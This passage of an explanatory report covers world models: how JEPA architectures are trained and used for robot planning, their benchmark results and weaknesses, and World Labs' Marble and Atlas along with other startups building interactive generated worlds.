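When a robot has to clear a table, the perception module locates the plates and the actor proposes a series of movements. The world model predicts the state after each movement, and the cost module adds up the costs, assigning a high one to a broken plate. The actor then changes the movements to lower the total. Because the modules are differentiable, it can use calculus to find which way to change each action, much as training does with parameters. Once the cost is low enough, the robot makes the first movement or two, observes the table again and makes a new plan. Engineers have long controlled machines this way, calling it model predictive control, but usually with equations of motion they wrote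 by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn the model, and proposes JEPA as the way to do it.

Planning like this is slow, so the paper also describes a faster mode in which the actor responds directly to what it perceives. The actor can learn to imitate the results of its own planning, so that it can eventually use a skill without having to plan.

LeCun also bases a safety claim on this design. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "by construction" such systems can only accomplish the goals people give them. The claim depends on the cost module expressing what people actually want.

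The paper was a proposal and reported no experiments on the complete system. LeCun also did not explain one of the hardest parts, which is how the configurator would learn to break a job into smaller goals. An agent must do this to clear a table or to do anything else that takes more than a few seconds.

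## How joint-embedding predictive architectures learn and plan

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which LeCun proposes as the world model in his blueprint, have controlled real robot arms in short tasks. Small JEPAs improved quickly in simulation in 2026, but many still fail when something as minor as the background colour changes.

### The training loss and collapse

Take a video of a robot arm pushing a block. One encoder, E, turns the current frame x into a latent representation, or code. A second encoder, E', which may be identical to the first, does the same for the next frame y. The predictor P receives the first code and the robot's action a, and guesses the second code. Training lowers the loss

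L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E'(y)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the guessed code and the actual one. If the guess is (0.5, 1.0) and the actual code is (0.7, 0.9), the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Internet video comes without a record of actions, so there the training program hides patches of a clip and the predictor guesses their codes from the visible patches.

This loss can fall to zero even when the codes contain no information about the video. If the encoders give every frame the same code, say (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) and match its target exactly. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the codes vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Language models and models that predict pixels don't have this problem because their targets come directly from the data. A JEPA produces its own targets, so its training needs some way to keep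 them informative.

### Three remedies for collapse

The oldest of the three remedies is a slowly updated target encoder. Training adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. After each step, the program moves the target encoder's parameters slightly towards the first encoder's:

target ← m × target + (1 − m) × first, with m just below 1.

Training never changes the target encoder directly to lower the loss, so the targets cannot quickly become trivial. This usually prevents collapse, but an encoder that gave every input the same code would still score perfectly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity, which makes it hard to say why it works.

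A second remedy adds penalties that depend on a whole batch of codes. VICReg, a 2022 method that LeCun helped develop, applies a variance penalty when any coordinate of the code varies too little across the batch, which rules out a constant code. A covariance penalty discourages coordinates from rising and falling together, which would make them repeat the same information. The JEPA world model PLDM uses this approach, but its loss has seven terms, and researchers must tune six settings to balance them.

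These penalties can also miss a badly shaped set of codes. Suppose each code is (g, g) or (g, −g) with equal probability, where g follows a bell curve with variance 1. Both coordinates then have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so neither penalty applies, even though all the codes lie on two crossing lines instead of spreading across the plane.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) use an X-shaped distribution like this one to test a third remedy, which constrains the entire distribution of codes. Their target is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. They proved that, among distributions with the same total spread, this one gives the lowest error on a standard measure when simple predictors later use the codes for tasks not known in advance.

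Checking the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so their method, SIGReg, checks it along one line at a time. It picks a random direction and projects every code onto it, which leaves one number x per code. It then compares these N numbers with a bell curve using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt.

Here φ(t) is the average of e^(itx) over the projected numbers, e^(−t²/2) is its value for a perfect bell curve, and w(t) gives more weight to small t. If every code is zero, φ(t) is 1 for all t, whereas the bell curve gives 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so a collapsed encoder incurs a penalty. In the X-shaped example, projecting onto a diagonal puts half the points at exactly zero, which the test also detects. SIGReg averages T over many directions and draws new ones at every training step. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 directions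 redrawn at each step can easily outperform thousands of fixed ones.

LeJEPA's loss combines the prediction error with SIGReg, so researchers tune only one weight. The method no longer needs a slow target encoder. But the theory behind it is in dispute. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the trained codes do not reach the isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari argue that the prediction loss prevents this because it ties the length of a code to its direction, while in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their looser constraint matched LeJEPA's accuracy on the image collection ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The constraint seems to prevent collapse well enough, even if a perfect Gaussian is the wrong target.

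### Planning in latent space

To plan, the program encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal. It then looks for actions that bring the predicted code close to the goal's code. A common way to search is the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw many random action sequences.
2. Run the predictor through each sequence, feeding each predicted code back in to get the next.
3. Score each sequence by the squared distance between its final code and the goal's code.
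4. Keep the best few, and draw new sequences around their average.
5. Repeat several times, carry out the first action of the final plan, look again and start over.

In a toy version, the code is a single number. The current image has code 0, the goal has code 4, and the predictor has learned the rule "next code = 0.9 × current code + action". The program plans two actions ahead with four candidates per round.

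| Round | Actions | Code after step 1 | Code after step 2 | Squared distance to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.41 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.44 (kept) |
| 1 | 0, 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 (kept) |
| 1 | −1, 2 | −1 | 1.1 | 8.41 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.04 (kept) |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.01 (kept) |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.41 |

The two best sequences in the first round average (1, 2), so the second round draws candidates around that average. The two best of those average (1.5, 2.5), which leads to a code of 3.85. The robot carries out only the first action, 1.5. If the next image has code 1.2 instead of the predicted 1.5, the program plans again from 1.2, so the error does not carry over into later plans.

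Errors build up within a single plan, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so long plans are much harder than short ones.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The best-known test of this method on real robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2*. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, using hidden patches and a slowly updated target encoder. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was a list of seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels.

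The researchers tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two labs absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, and in one lab with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had adapted to predict the effects of the robot's actions. Each model had ten attempts per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
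|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took 4 minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC also tested ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos's much smaller search makes the comparison of success rates somewhat unfair to it. Cosmos was also not built for control, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to use it that way.

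The researchers gave the robot a good deal of help. For picking and placing, they supplied a picture of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination, as well as the final goal. The program worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps, 18 in all, which took nearly five minutes of planning. The researchers therefore did the job of LeCun's configurator, which is supposed to break a task into smaller goals. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

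### What JEPA training can recover

Later work moved to much smaller models. LeWorldModel (LeWM), released in March 2026, uses SIGReg and trains its encoder and predictor together from raw images. It has 15 million parameters, describes each frame with 192 numbers and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, with broadly similar success rates. LeWM did worse than competing models on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that this environment has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

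A model can predict its own codes well without those codes corresponding neatly to anything in the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when they do. In their setup, the world has hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and an unknown process turns them into images. Each variable z follows a Gaussian and drifts between frames according to

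z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is also Gaussian. A coordinate of the code may depend on the hidden variables partly in a straight-line way and partly through squares, cubes and so on. If w1, w2, w3 and so on are the shares of its variance that come from each part, its correlation from one frame to the next is

w1 × ρ + w2 × ρ² + w3 × ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Training favours high correlation and therefore linear codes. Together with the Gaussian constraint, this means the code must be the list of true variables, rotated or mirrored. Both preserve distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to the goal chooses the same actions as it would with the true variables.

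The researchers also proved a converse: among a broad class of worlds, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. They tested this with images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear readout of the codes explained 95% of the variation in the angles. When the images came from an agent moving the arm towards targets, the readout explained about 80% of the variation in each angle at the best spacing between frames, and less on average at other spacings. In the reverse direction, the angles explained at most 50% of the variation in the codes, compared with 95% in the Gaussian case. This limits the result in practice, because most recordings of robots show them pursuing a goal. The researchers recommend collecting data from movement that is closer to random. Their proof also covers only how the model represents the state of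 the world, but planning also depends on learning the effects of actions.

Two later theory papers make extra assumptions to go beyond recovering a rotated mixture of the variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses the agent's actions to recover each variable separately, and *DSReg* (2026) also aims to recover individual variables.

### Where current models are brittle

Also in May, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested several world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWM solved 50.8% of the problems in the unaltered task, but only 6% when the background colour changed, 12% when the pusher's colour changed, and 22% when the block's colour changed. PLDM was about as sensitive to colour changes. DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from a huge variety of images, started much lower, at 20%, but fell only to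 between 10% and 18%.

This casts doubt on the idea that a JEPA keeps what matters and discards the rest. The training loss encourages the encoder to discard what is unpredictable, not what is irrelevant. A background colour that never changes during a video is perfectly predictable, so encoding it does not increase the loss. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) describes the same weakness in another test, where irrelevant visual changes badly hurt planning even though objects still moved in the same way.

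A JEPA can also fail to encode the part of the image that matters. According to *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), LeWM's code barely changed in response to actions when most of the picture stood still. Neither the pusher nor the objects could be read from the code, and the planner scored every plan about equally. The fix was to train a small extra network to work out the action from two successive codes, which forces the encoder to record whatever the action changed. *CF-JEPA* (2026) adds the same kind of training to make LeWM more robust.

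### LeWAM and the late-2026 models

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, also use actions to shape the code, but they do so by training a policy, which proposes actions, alongside the encoder and predictor. Their model has about 17 million parameters. When planning, it starts with plausible action sequences from the policy instead of random ones, then uses calculus to adjust each sequence so that its predicted result moves closer to the goal.

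On simulated object-handling tasks, LeWAM raised the average success rate from LeWM's 28.6% to 89.7%. On long-horizon tasks, where the goal was 100 steps away, or only five or ten seconds of recorded motion, it raised the average from 10.9% to 46.2%. Its long-horizon success rate was 82% at moving a cube, 56% in a scene with a drawer and a window, 43% on Push-T and only 3% on a button puzzle. LeWAM also planned about 32 times faster than LeWM.

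Some of these benchmarks are easier than they sound. Fu and colleagues found that under the original rules for the cube task, with a goal 25 steps away, a robot that did nothing succeeded 42.7% of the time. They tightened the rules, which cut this to 2.7%. In a tool-hanging task, where LeWAM scored 94.7% and LeWM 35.4%, doing nothing still succeeded 22.7% of the time. This is far too little to explain LeWAM's lead, but it makes LeWM's score less impressive.

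On a real robot LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 35, and π0.5, a much larger model that takes instructions in words, succeeded in 26. With so few attempts, the three are hard to tell apart. The robot also followed LeWAM's policy directly, with no planning, so the trial does not show whether its gains in planning carry over to the real world. (Confusingly, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) introduces a different model with the same name, which its developers have not yet applied to real-world data.)

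凤凰网's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhicheng AI and researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford extended this line of work to spoken-style instructions with JEPA Dots. The part of the model that predicts results doesn't receive the instruction, because picking up the red cup has the same effect whichever cup the user asked for. The 39-million-parameter model succeeded 84.9% of the time on 40 tasks it had trained on, slightly more often than two small models that combine vision, language and action.

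None of the main papers lists AMI Labs as an affiliation.

| Work | Date | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues) | June 2025 | Meta, with Mila and Polytechnique Montréal |
| LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun) | November 2025 | Brown, New York University, Meta |
| LeWM (Maes and colleagues) | March 2026 | Mila and Université de Montréal, New York University, Samsung, Brown |
| Recovery proof (Klindt and colleagues) | May 2026 | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, New York University, Brown |
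| Brittleness tests (Maes and colleagues) | May 2026 | Mila, New York University, Brown, Oxford and others |
| LeWAM (Fu and colleagues) | October 2026 | UC San Diego, ETH Zurich, University of British Columbia, Brown |

The papers are still connected to AMI through two of their co-authors. LeCun co-wrote the first five, listing New York University as his affiliation in 2026, and Michael Rabbat, who now runs AMI's work on world models, co-wrote V-JEPA 2 at Meta. The papers are evidence about the approach AMI is betting on, but they are little evidence of how well AMI's own models work or whether those models have the same weaknesses.

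### The dispute over predicting pixels

LeCun called pixel prediction a false problem in the September keynote that 雷峰网 reproduced. Pascale Fung of AMI argued at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. The reasoning is that a model that predicts pixels has to spend capacity on unpredictable detail, as in the example of the car and the leaves.

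Averaging possible outcomes makes the problem worse. If a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Modern video generators mostly avoid this by sampling one possible future, but they still have to fill in all the detail. JEPAs do not fully avoid averaging. If a cup might fall to the left or the right, the direction is too important for the encoder to discard, and a predictor trained on squared error will output a code between those for the two outcomes.

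The best evidence for LeCun's view comes from planning. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares several frozen video encoders by training the same small predictor on top of each and using the resulting models to plan simulated robot tasks. With V-JEPA encoders, the planner almost always succeeded. With encoders trained to reconstruct pixels or to match related clips, it failed most of the time. On a task missing from the predictors' training data, the V-JEPA models kept about nine-tenths of their success rate, while VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels, never succeeded. This comparison is fairer than the one with Cosmos because the predictor and planner are the same throughout. But the encoders still differ in their training data, and VideoMAEv2 dates from 2023 and is not a generative world model of the kind companies now sell.

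V-JEPA encoders also performed well on degraded images in that study, whereas LeWM failed when a colour changed. This may be because V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of varied video, while LeWM was trained on recordings of one simulated task at a time. If so, robustness depends at least as much on broad training data, which generative models can also use, as on avoiding pixel prediction.

Defenders of generative models have practical arguments. People can look at a generated video and see that a cup has passed through a table. To inspect LeWM's predictions, its developers had to train a separate network to turn the codes back into pictures, which lost fine details such as the angle of the gripper. Visible output can also help train and test other agents. Maes and colleagues list generative models that imitate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike and help agents learn from fewer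 real attempts, and others that test robot policies. And a company can sell images, videos and 3D scenes to people, while a list of 192 numbers is useful only as part of a larger system.

Cosmos also predicts in a compressed latent space, so the two camps are less sharply divided than they appear in the debate. They disagree over whether the learned codes should contain enough information to reconstruct what the camera saw, as those in Cosmos do. For choosing a robot's next movement, the evidence so far favours leaving much of that information out. It is harder to say in advance what a general-purpose model can omit. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes the related point that researchers do not yet know which aspects of the world a world model should capture.

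## World Labs and the startups generating interactive worlds

World Labs sells pictures, videos and 3D scenes, visible output that a JEPA does not produce. Its main product, Marble, generates a scene once and saves it. Other startups, and World Labs in some of its models, generate each frame live as the user moves around. Saved scenes stay consistent but are mostly static, while live scenes can respond to the user but tend to lose earlier details and become less consistent over time.

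### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li uses "spatial intelligence" to mean the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. In the June 2026 essay that sorted world models into renderers, simulators and planners, she grants that language models have an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning. But she objects that they learn the statistical structure of text, while acting in the physical world depends on the structure of space and time. A world model should learn how light falls, what a garden looks like from an angle nobody has photographed, and how things move when pushed.

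Li considers the simulator the most important of the three kinds. In the World Labs essay, she calls language "an abstraction of the world" and pixels "a projection of it", but says geometry, physics and dynamics are the world itself. A model that got those right could predict both what a viewer would see and what a robot's action would cause. She therefore expects the three kinds to merge. A model that captured how a cup sits on a table could draw it from any side, predict what happens when someone pushes it, and plan how a hand should pick it up.

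The cup also shows where this argument is weakest. An opaque mug with a lid looks the same whether it is full or empty, but the full one is harder to push. To draw the mug, a model needs its shape and surface. To predict the push, it also needs the mug's weight and its friction with the table. A model could learn shape and surface from millions of photographs and still learn little about weight or friction. Li accepts part of this, noting that 3D data with material properties is far scarcer than internet video and that training for beauty can reduce the precision a robot needs. She calls reconciling these demands in one model the field's defining open problem.

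### From startup to part of AMD

Li founded World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, her former doctoral student, Ben Mildenhall and others. Mildenhall was first author of the paper on NeRF, an influential method for reconstructing a scene from photographs with a neural network. The company had raised about $230 million before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). It raised another $1 billion in February 2026, including $200 million from the design-software maker Autodesk, which also became an adviser, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). In July the company bought SceniX, a robotics company.

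AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 13 November for $8.2 billion in shares, nearly seven times what investors had put in. The startup had about 70 employees and had barely begun to sell its products, according to 虎嗅网's *曾在餐馆打工的她，创业不到3年，把公司卖了82亿美元* (2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist. Her team will continue its work on foundation models and help AMD's engineers plan future hardware, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). AMD was already an investor and had worked with World Labs on running its models on AMD chips. The price therefore reflects what AMD hopes to learn about chip design as well as any demand for generated worlds.

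World Labs aims its products at film-makers, game developers, designers and robotics companies. Film-makers can use a generated scene to try out camera movements, and robotics companies can use one to train robots. When Marble launched in November 2025, its plans ranged from free to $95 a month. In January 2026 World Labs added an API that lets other companies' software request scenes. The company's published case studies cover many of these uses, but they are better evidence of what people can make with Marble than of how many will pay for it.

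### How Marble builds a scene that lasts

Marble stores a scene as Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged, semi-transparent blobs. Each splat has a centre μ, a colour and a maximum opacity o. A matrix Σ records its width in three directions and its orientation. At a point x in space, its opacity is

opacity(x) = o × exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A splat's opacity is highest at its centre and falls to 61% of that maximum one width away and 14% two widths away. Thousands of splats can form a wall if they are thin and flat, or a bush if they are tiny.

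To colour one pixel, the program finds the splats along the pixel's line of sight and blends them from front to back. Suppose a red splat with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, and the background is white. Red contributes 0.6 of the colour and lets 0.4 of the light through. Blue contributes half of that, 0.2, and white contributes the remaining 0.2. These sums are simple enough for a web browser to redraw the scene as the user moves.

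Splats were originally a way of reconstructing real places. A program started with many photographs of a scene and adjusted the splats until the rendered images matched them. Marble can start from a single photograph or a sentence, so it has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes the process from the user's side:

1. The user supplies text, images, a short video or a rough 3D layout. Several images can show different sides of the same place.
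2. Marble generates a complete scene, including the parts that no image shows.
3. The user edits it, for example by removing a chair or turning the back wall into a stage.
4. If the scene is too small or blurry in places, the user selects a region and Marble generates more of it. The user can also join several scenes together.
5. Marble exports the result as splats, as a video or as a mesh, which is a surface made of triangles.

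A tool called Chisel gives more control over the layout. The user places boxes and planes to set where the walls and furniture go, then describes the style in words. The same layout can become an art museum or a Scandinavian bedroom.

World Labs' announcement does not explain how Marble's network works, but the company has described how its newer model, Atlas, turns pictures into splats. Atlas generates new views of the scene together with depth maps, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel. Simple geometry then places each pixel in space. If a pixel is u pixels to the right of the image centre, the camera's focal length is f pixels and the depth is d, the point lies u × d / f to the right of the camera's axis. With u = 200, f = 1,000 and d = 5 metres, it is 1 metre to the right and 5 metres ahead. According to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, many such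 points form a cloud, and Atlas fills the gaps between them to make a complete splat scene.

A bookshelf in a saved scene stays where it is when the user turns away, because the file records its position. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) therefore promised scenes that people could explore with "no time limits, no morphing, no inconsistency". However, *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* points out that the objects in Marble's scenes are static. Marble can add drifting smoke or flickering flames to an exported video, but not to the 3D scene.

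A physics engine can add motion using the simplified mesh that Marble exports, but the result depends on the geometry. Li warns that generated surfaces can look right and still pass through one another or have the wrong scale. A cup takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 0.75 metres high, but 0.55 seconds if the model has generated the room at twice its real scale. A picture of the room would look the same, but a robot trained in that simulation would reach for a real cup too late.

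### How a model generates a world live

A live generator works without a saved scene. It produces a frame, takes in the user's next key press or camera movement, and produces the next one. World Labs previewed one such model, RTFM, in October 2025. According to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces RealTime Frame Model (RTFM)*, it runs on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

Most such models make each frame by diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in several steps. In the version that Atlas uses, called rectified flow, training starts with a real frame x and an equally large array of noise ε. The program mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

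x_t = (1 − t) × x + t × ε.

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a frame, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. For example, if a pixel has a true brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Moving back by half of that gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the true value.

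The network has no true picture to work from when it generates, so its first prediction is an average over many possible pictures. Each step moves the prediction closer to one of them, and different starting noise leads to different pictures. More steps usually mean better pictures, but a model running live at 24 frames a second has only about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Many models save time by working on compressed latent representations and converting them to pixels at the end.

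To make the world respond, developers also give the network the recent frames and the user's action. Each training example pairs these with the frame that came next. In a corridor, the left wall slides into view after "turn left" and the door at the end gets bigger after "walk forward", so the network has to use the action to predict both. Video games are a good source of such examples because software can log every key press alongside the picture.

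The model can attend to only a limited number of past frames. If it can use the last ten seconds and the user looks away from a room for twelve, it no longer has any frames showing the room. It will then generate a new room, perhaps with a window where the bookshelf was. RTFM reduces this problem by storing a camera position with each frame. When the user returns, the program can retrieve frames taken nearby, however old they are. The stored positions serve as a kind of map, but the model still has to generate the new view correctly from the retrieved frames.

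Errors also accumulate, because the model learns from real frames but has to continue from its own. Suppose each frame adds a new error d and multiplies the error it inherits by a. The error then changes from frame to frame according to

next error = a × current error + d.

With d = 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error after 240 frames, or ten seconds, depends heavily on a. If a is 0.95, the error levels off at 0.02, which few people would notice. If a is 1, it reaches 0.24. If a is 1.02, the formula gives 5.7, which is so far above the scale's maximum that the picture would have fallen apart long before. Real errors are more complicated, but this is why small flaws can turn into smeared faces or melting walls. Developers try to lower a by training the model on noisy past frames or on its own output, so it learns to repair mistakes. Unlike a robot that plans with a JEPA, a live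 generator has no outside world to check its predictions against.

### Atlas

Atlas, which World Labs announced in September 2026, can produce live frames and saved 3D scenes. It handles text, images, camera positions and depth maps. Like most language models, it is an autoregressive transformer, but the items it generates in sequence include whole images, each produced by diffusion.

Because every image has an exact camera position, a user can place two unrelated photographs some distance apart, and Atlas will generate a hallway or doorway between them. It can produce up to a minute of video along a path the user draws, at 1440p, which is sharper than ordinary HD. It can also reconstruct real places from photographs, and can use more than a hundred of them. World Labs built a model of Stanford's main quadrangle from up to 25 ground-level pictures, then flew a virtual camera high above it.

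Human raters compared videos from Atlas with those from five other models, judging which better followed an intended camera path. They preferred Atlas 75% of the time against MiniMax H3, the closest rival, and 94% of the time against Seedance 2.5. But Atlas received the path as exact coordinates, while the others received a description in words, and World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The test is good evidence that Atlas gives film-makers more control, but not that it represents space more accurately, since a rival could have modeled the scene correctly and still misinterpreted the description.

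The reconstruction test is more informative because it compares each predicted point with a measured one. Atlas's average error was 2.5% of the distance to the point, or 25 centimetres for a wall ten metres away. The best of five specialised open-source models averaged 2.9%. Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven collections of scenes, although on KITTI, a set of street scenes, it led only narrowly, with 6.00% against 6.02%. On the seventh, one of the specialised models had an error of 4.0%, compared with 4.2% for Atlas. World Labs ran all these tests itself and, as Rubloff notes, released no paper, model card or code with the announcement.

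World Labs expects Atlas to keep improving with more training compute, as it did during development. The announcement gives no model sizes, amounts of compute or fitted curve, so outsiders can't compare its returns to scale with Chinchilla's. If the trend holds, it will raise the cost of competing, which may help explain why World Labs wanted to join a chipmaker.

On 5 November World Labs presented Frameboy, a version of Atlas that users can explore in real time. A week later it opened Atlas to the public and to developers. In 爱范儿's *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026), a reviewer turned a childlike drawing of houses and trees into a 3D scene. Chisel's built-in agent assembled the plain shapes and repaired floating or overlapping parts, then Atlas added the appearance. The agent plans scenes using Gemini 4 Argon, Google's language model. World Labs was founded on the belief that language is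 not enough, but this use of a language model fits Li's view that language models and world models do different jobs.

### Other startups and their products

Decart brought live generation to a wide audience in October 2024 with Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft. The program had no game code and generated every frame from the player's key presses and mouse movements. Players soon found that the landscape could change when they looked at the ground and back up, as would be expected of a model with a short memory. Decart released the weights of a smaller version and later launched MirageLSD, which restyles live video as it arrives.

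Odyssey's Odyssey-2 Pro streams interactive video at 720p and 22 frames a second for minutes at a time, according to eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*. Developers can build it into their own applications. Runway, best known for video generators used in film, introduced three versions of GWM-1 in December 2025, one each for explorable places, talking characters and robots. All three generate frames in response to a user's input or a robot's commands.

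Overworld is a small Rhode Island company whose founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctorate on language models because he thought fundamental research on them was largely over. He told the Associated Press that his company puts interaction, such as letting players walk through doors, above everything else (*‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*, 2026). In January 2026 it released the weights of Waypoint-1, a model that responds to mouse and keyboard input and is small enough to run on a powerful home computer.

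General Intuition aims instead to train agents that decide what to do from what they see. In Li's terms, it is mainly building a planner. The company grew out of Medal, a service for sharing video game clips, and raised about $134 million for this work in October 2025. It launched with a large collection of clips but no world for the public to explore.

All five companies face the same trade-off as World Labs. A game can tolerate a wall that changes colour, and may even benefit from surprises, but a robot company needs the wall to stay where it is and the generated robot to fail whenever the real one would. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* explains that simulation is attractive because collecting enough robot data by having people operate the machines is too expensive. Simulated practice is cheaper, but it is useful only if what the robot learns also works on real machines.

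### Tests of consistency and physics

Two benchmarks from early 2025 separately measure qualities that are hard to tell apart in a convincing video. *WorldScore*, by Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025), tests generated worlds on 3,000 examples, each with a starting image, a description and a camera path. Seven measures cover instruction-following, consistency and visual quality, and three more cover motion.

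The best 3D method, WonderWorld, averaged 72.7 out of 100 on the first seven measures, about ten points above the best video model, CogVideoX. WonderWorld's scenes don't move, so it scored zero on the other three, and its average over all ten fell to 50.9, below CogVideoX's 59.1. Whether saved scenes or generated video ranks higher therefore depends on how much weight motion gets. The benchmark is not fully independent of the companies and methods in question, because Li is one of its authors, and Duan and Yu helped develop WonderWorld.

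Physics-IQ tests how well a video model predicts physical events, which is closer to what a robot needs. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 short experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets, each twice and from three angles. A model received the beginning of a clip, either as video or as a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. They set 100% at the similarity between two real recordings of the same experiment, so that a model would not lose points for natural variation.

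The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5% when given several seconds of video. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%. Yet Sora's videos were the most realistic, as measured by how often a language model could pick the generated video out of a pair. The language model was right about Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Across the models, the researchers found no significant link between realism and physical accuracy.

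The scoring is strict, and a generator loses points for moving the camera or cutting to another shot, which has little to do with physics. The results are also nearly two years old, so they are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 do. Later in 2025, MAGI-1, a Chinese model that generates video piece by piece, scored 56% with video as input, according to its developers, almost double VideoPoet's score. The finding about realism should last longer because it concerns the method of judging, and both people and language models can be fooled by a video that gets the physics wrong.

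Atlas's own demonstrations show how hard it is to judge accuracy by eye. From one photograph of a garden, Atlas produced an aerial view in which the garden was right and everything around it was invented. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. The first view had looked plausible too, and a viewer who had never been there could not have known which parts were real. That view showed that Atlas had learned how a garden's appearance changes with the viewpoint and what tends to stand near gardens, but checking whether the house was in the right place took another photograph.

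The equivalent check for physics is to push a real object and compare its motion with the simulation. World Labs is trying to build such checks into its robotics work, which it calls "real-to-sim-to-real". The team records a real task, uses Atlas to help build a simulated copy, varies the objects and lighting, trains the robot in the copy, and then tests it on the real task. If the robot succeeds in simulation but fails on the real task, something in the copy was wrong, even if it looked realistic.

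## Liquid AI and models built with less attention

Liquid AI builds small language models that run on phones, laptops and other devices. It believes that specialised models on the user's device can serve many needs better than one giant model in a data centre. To make its models fast on ordinary chips, it replaces most of the usual attention layers with ones that need less computation.

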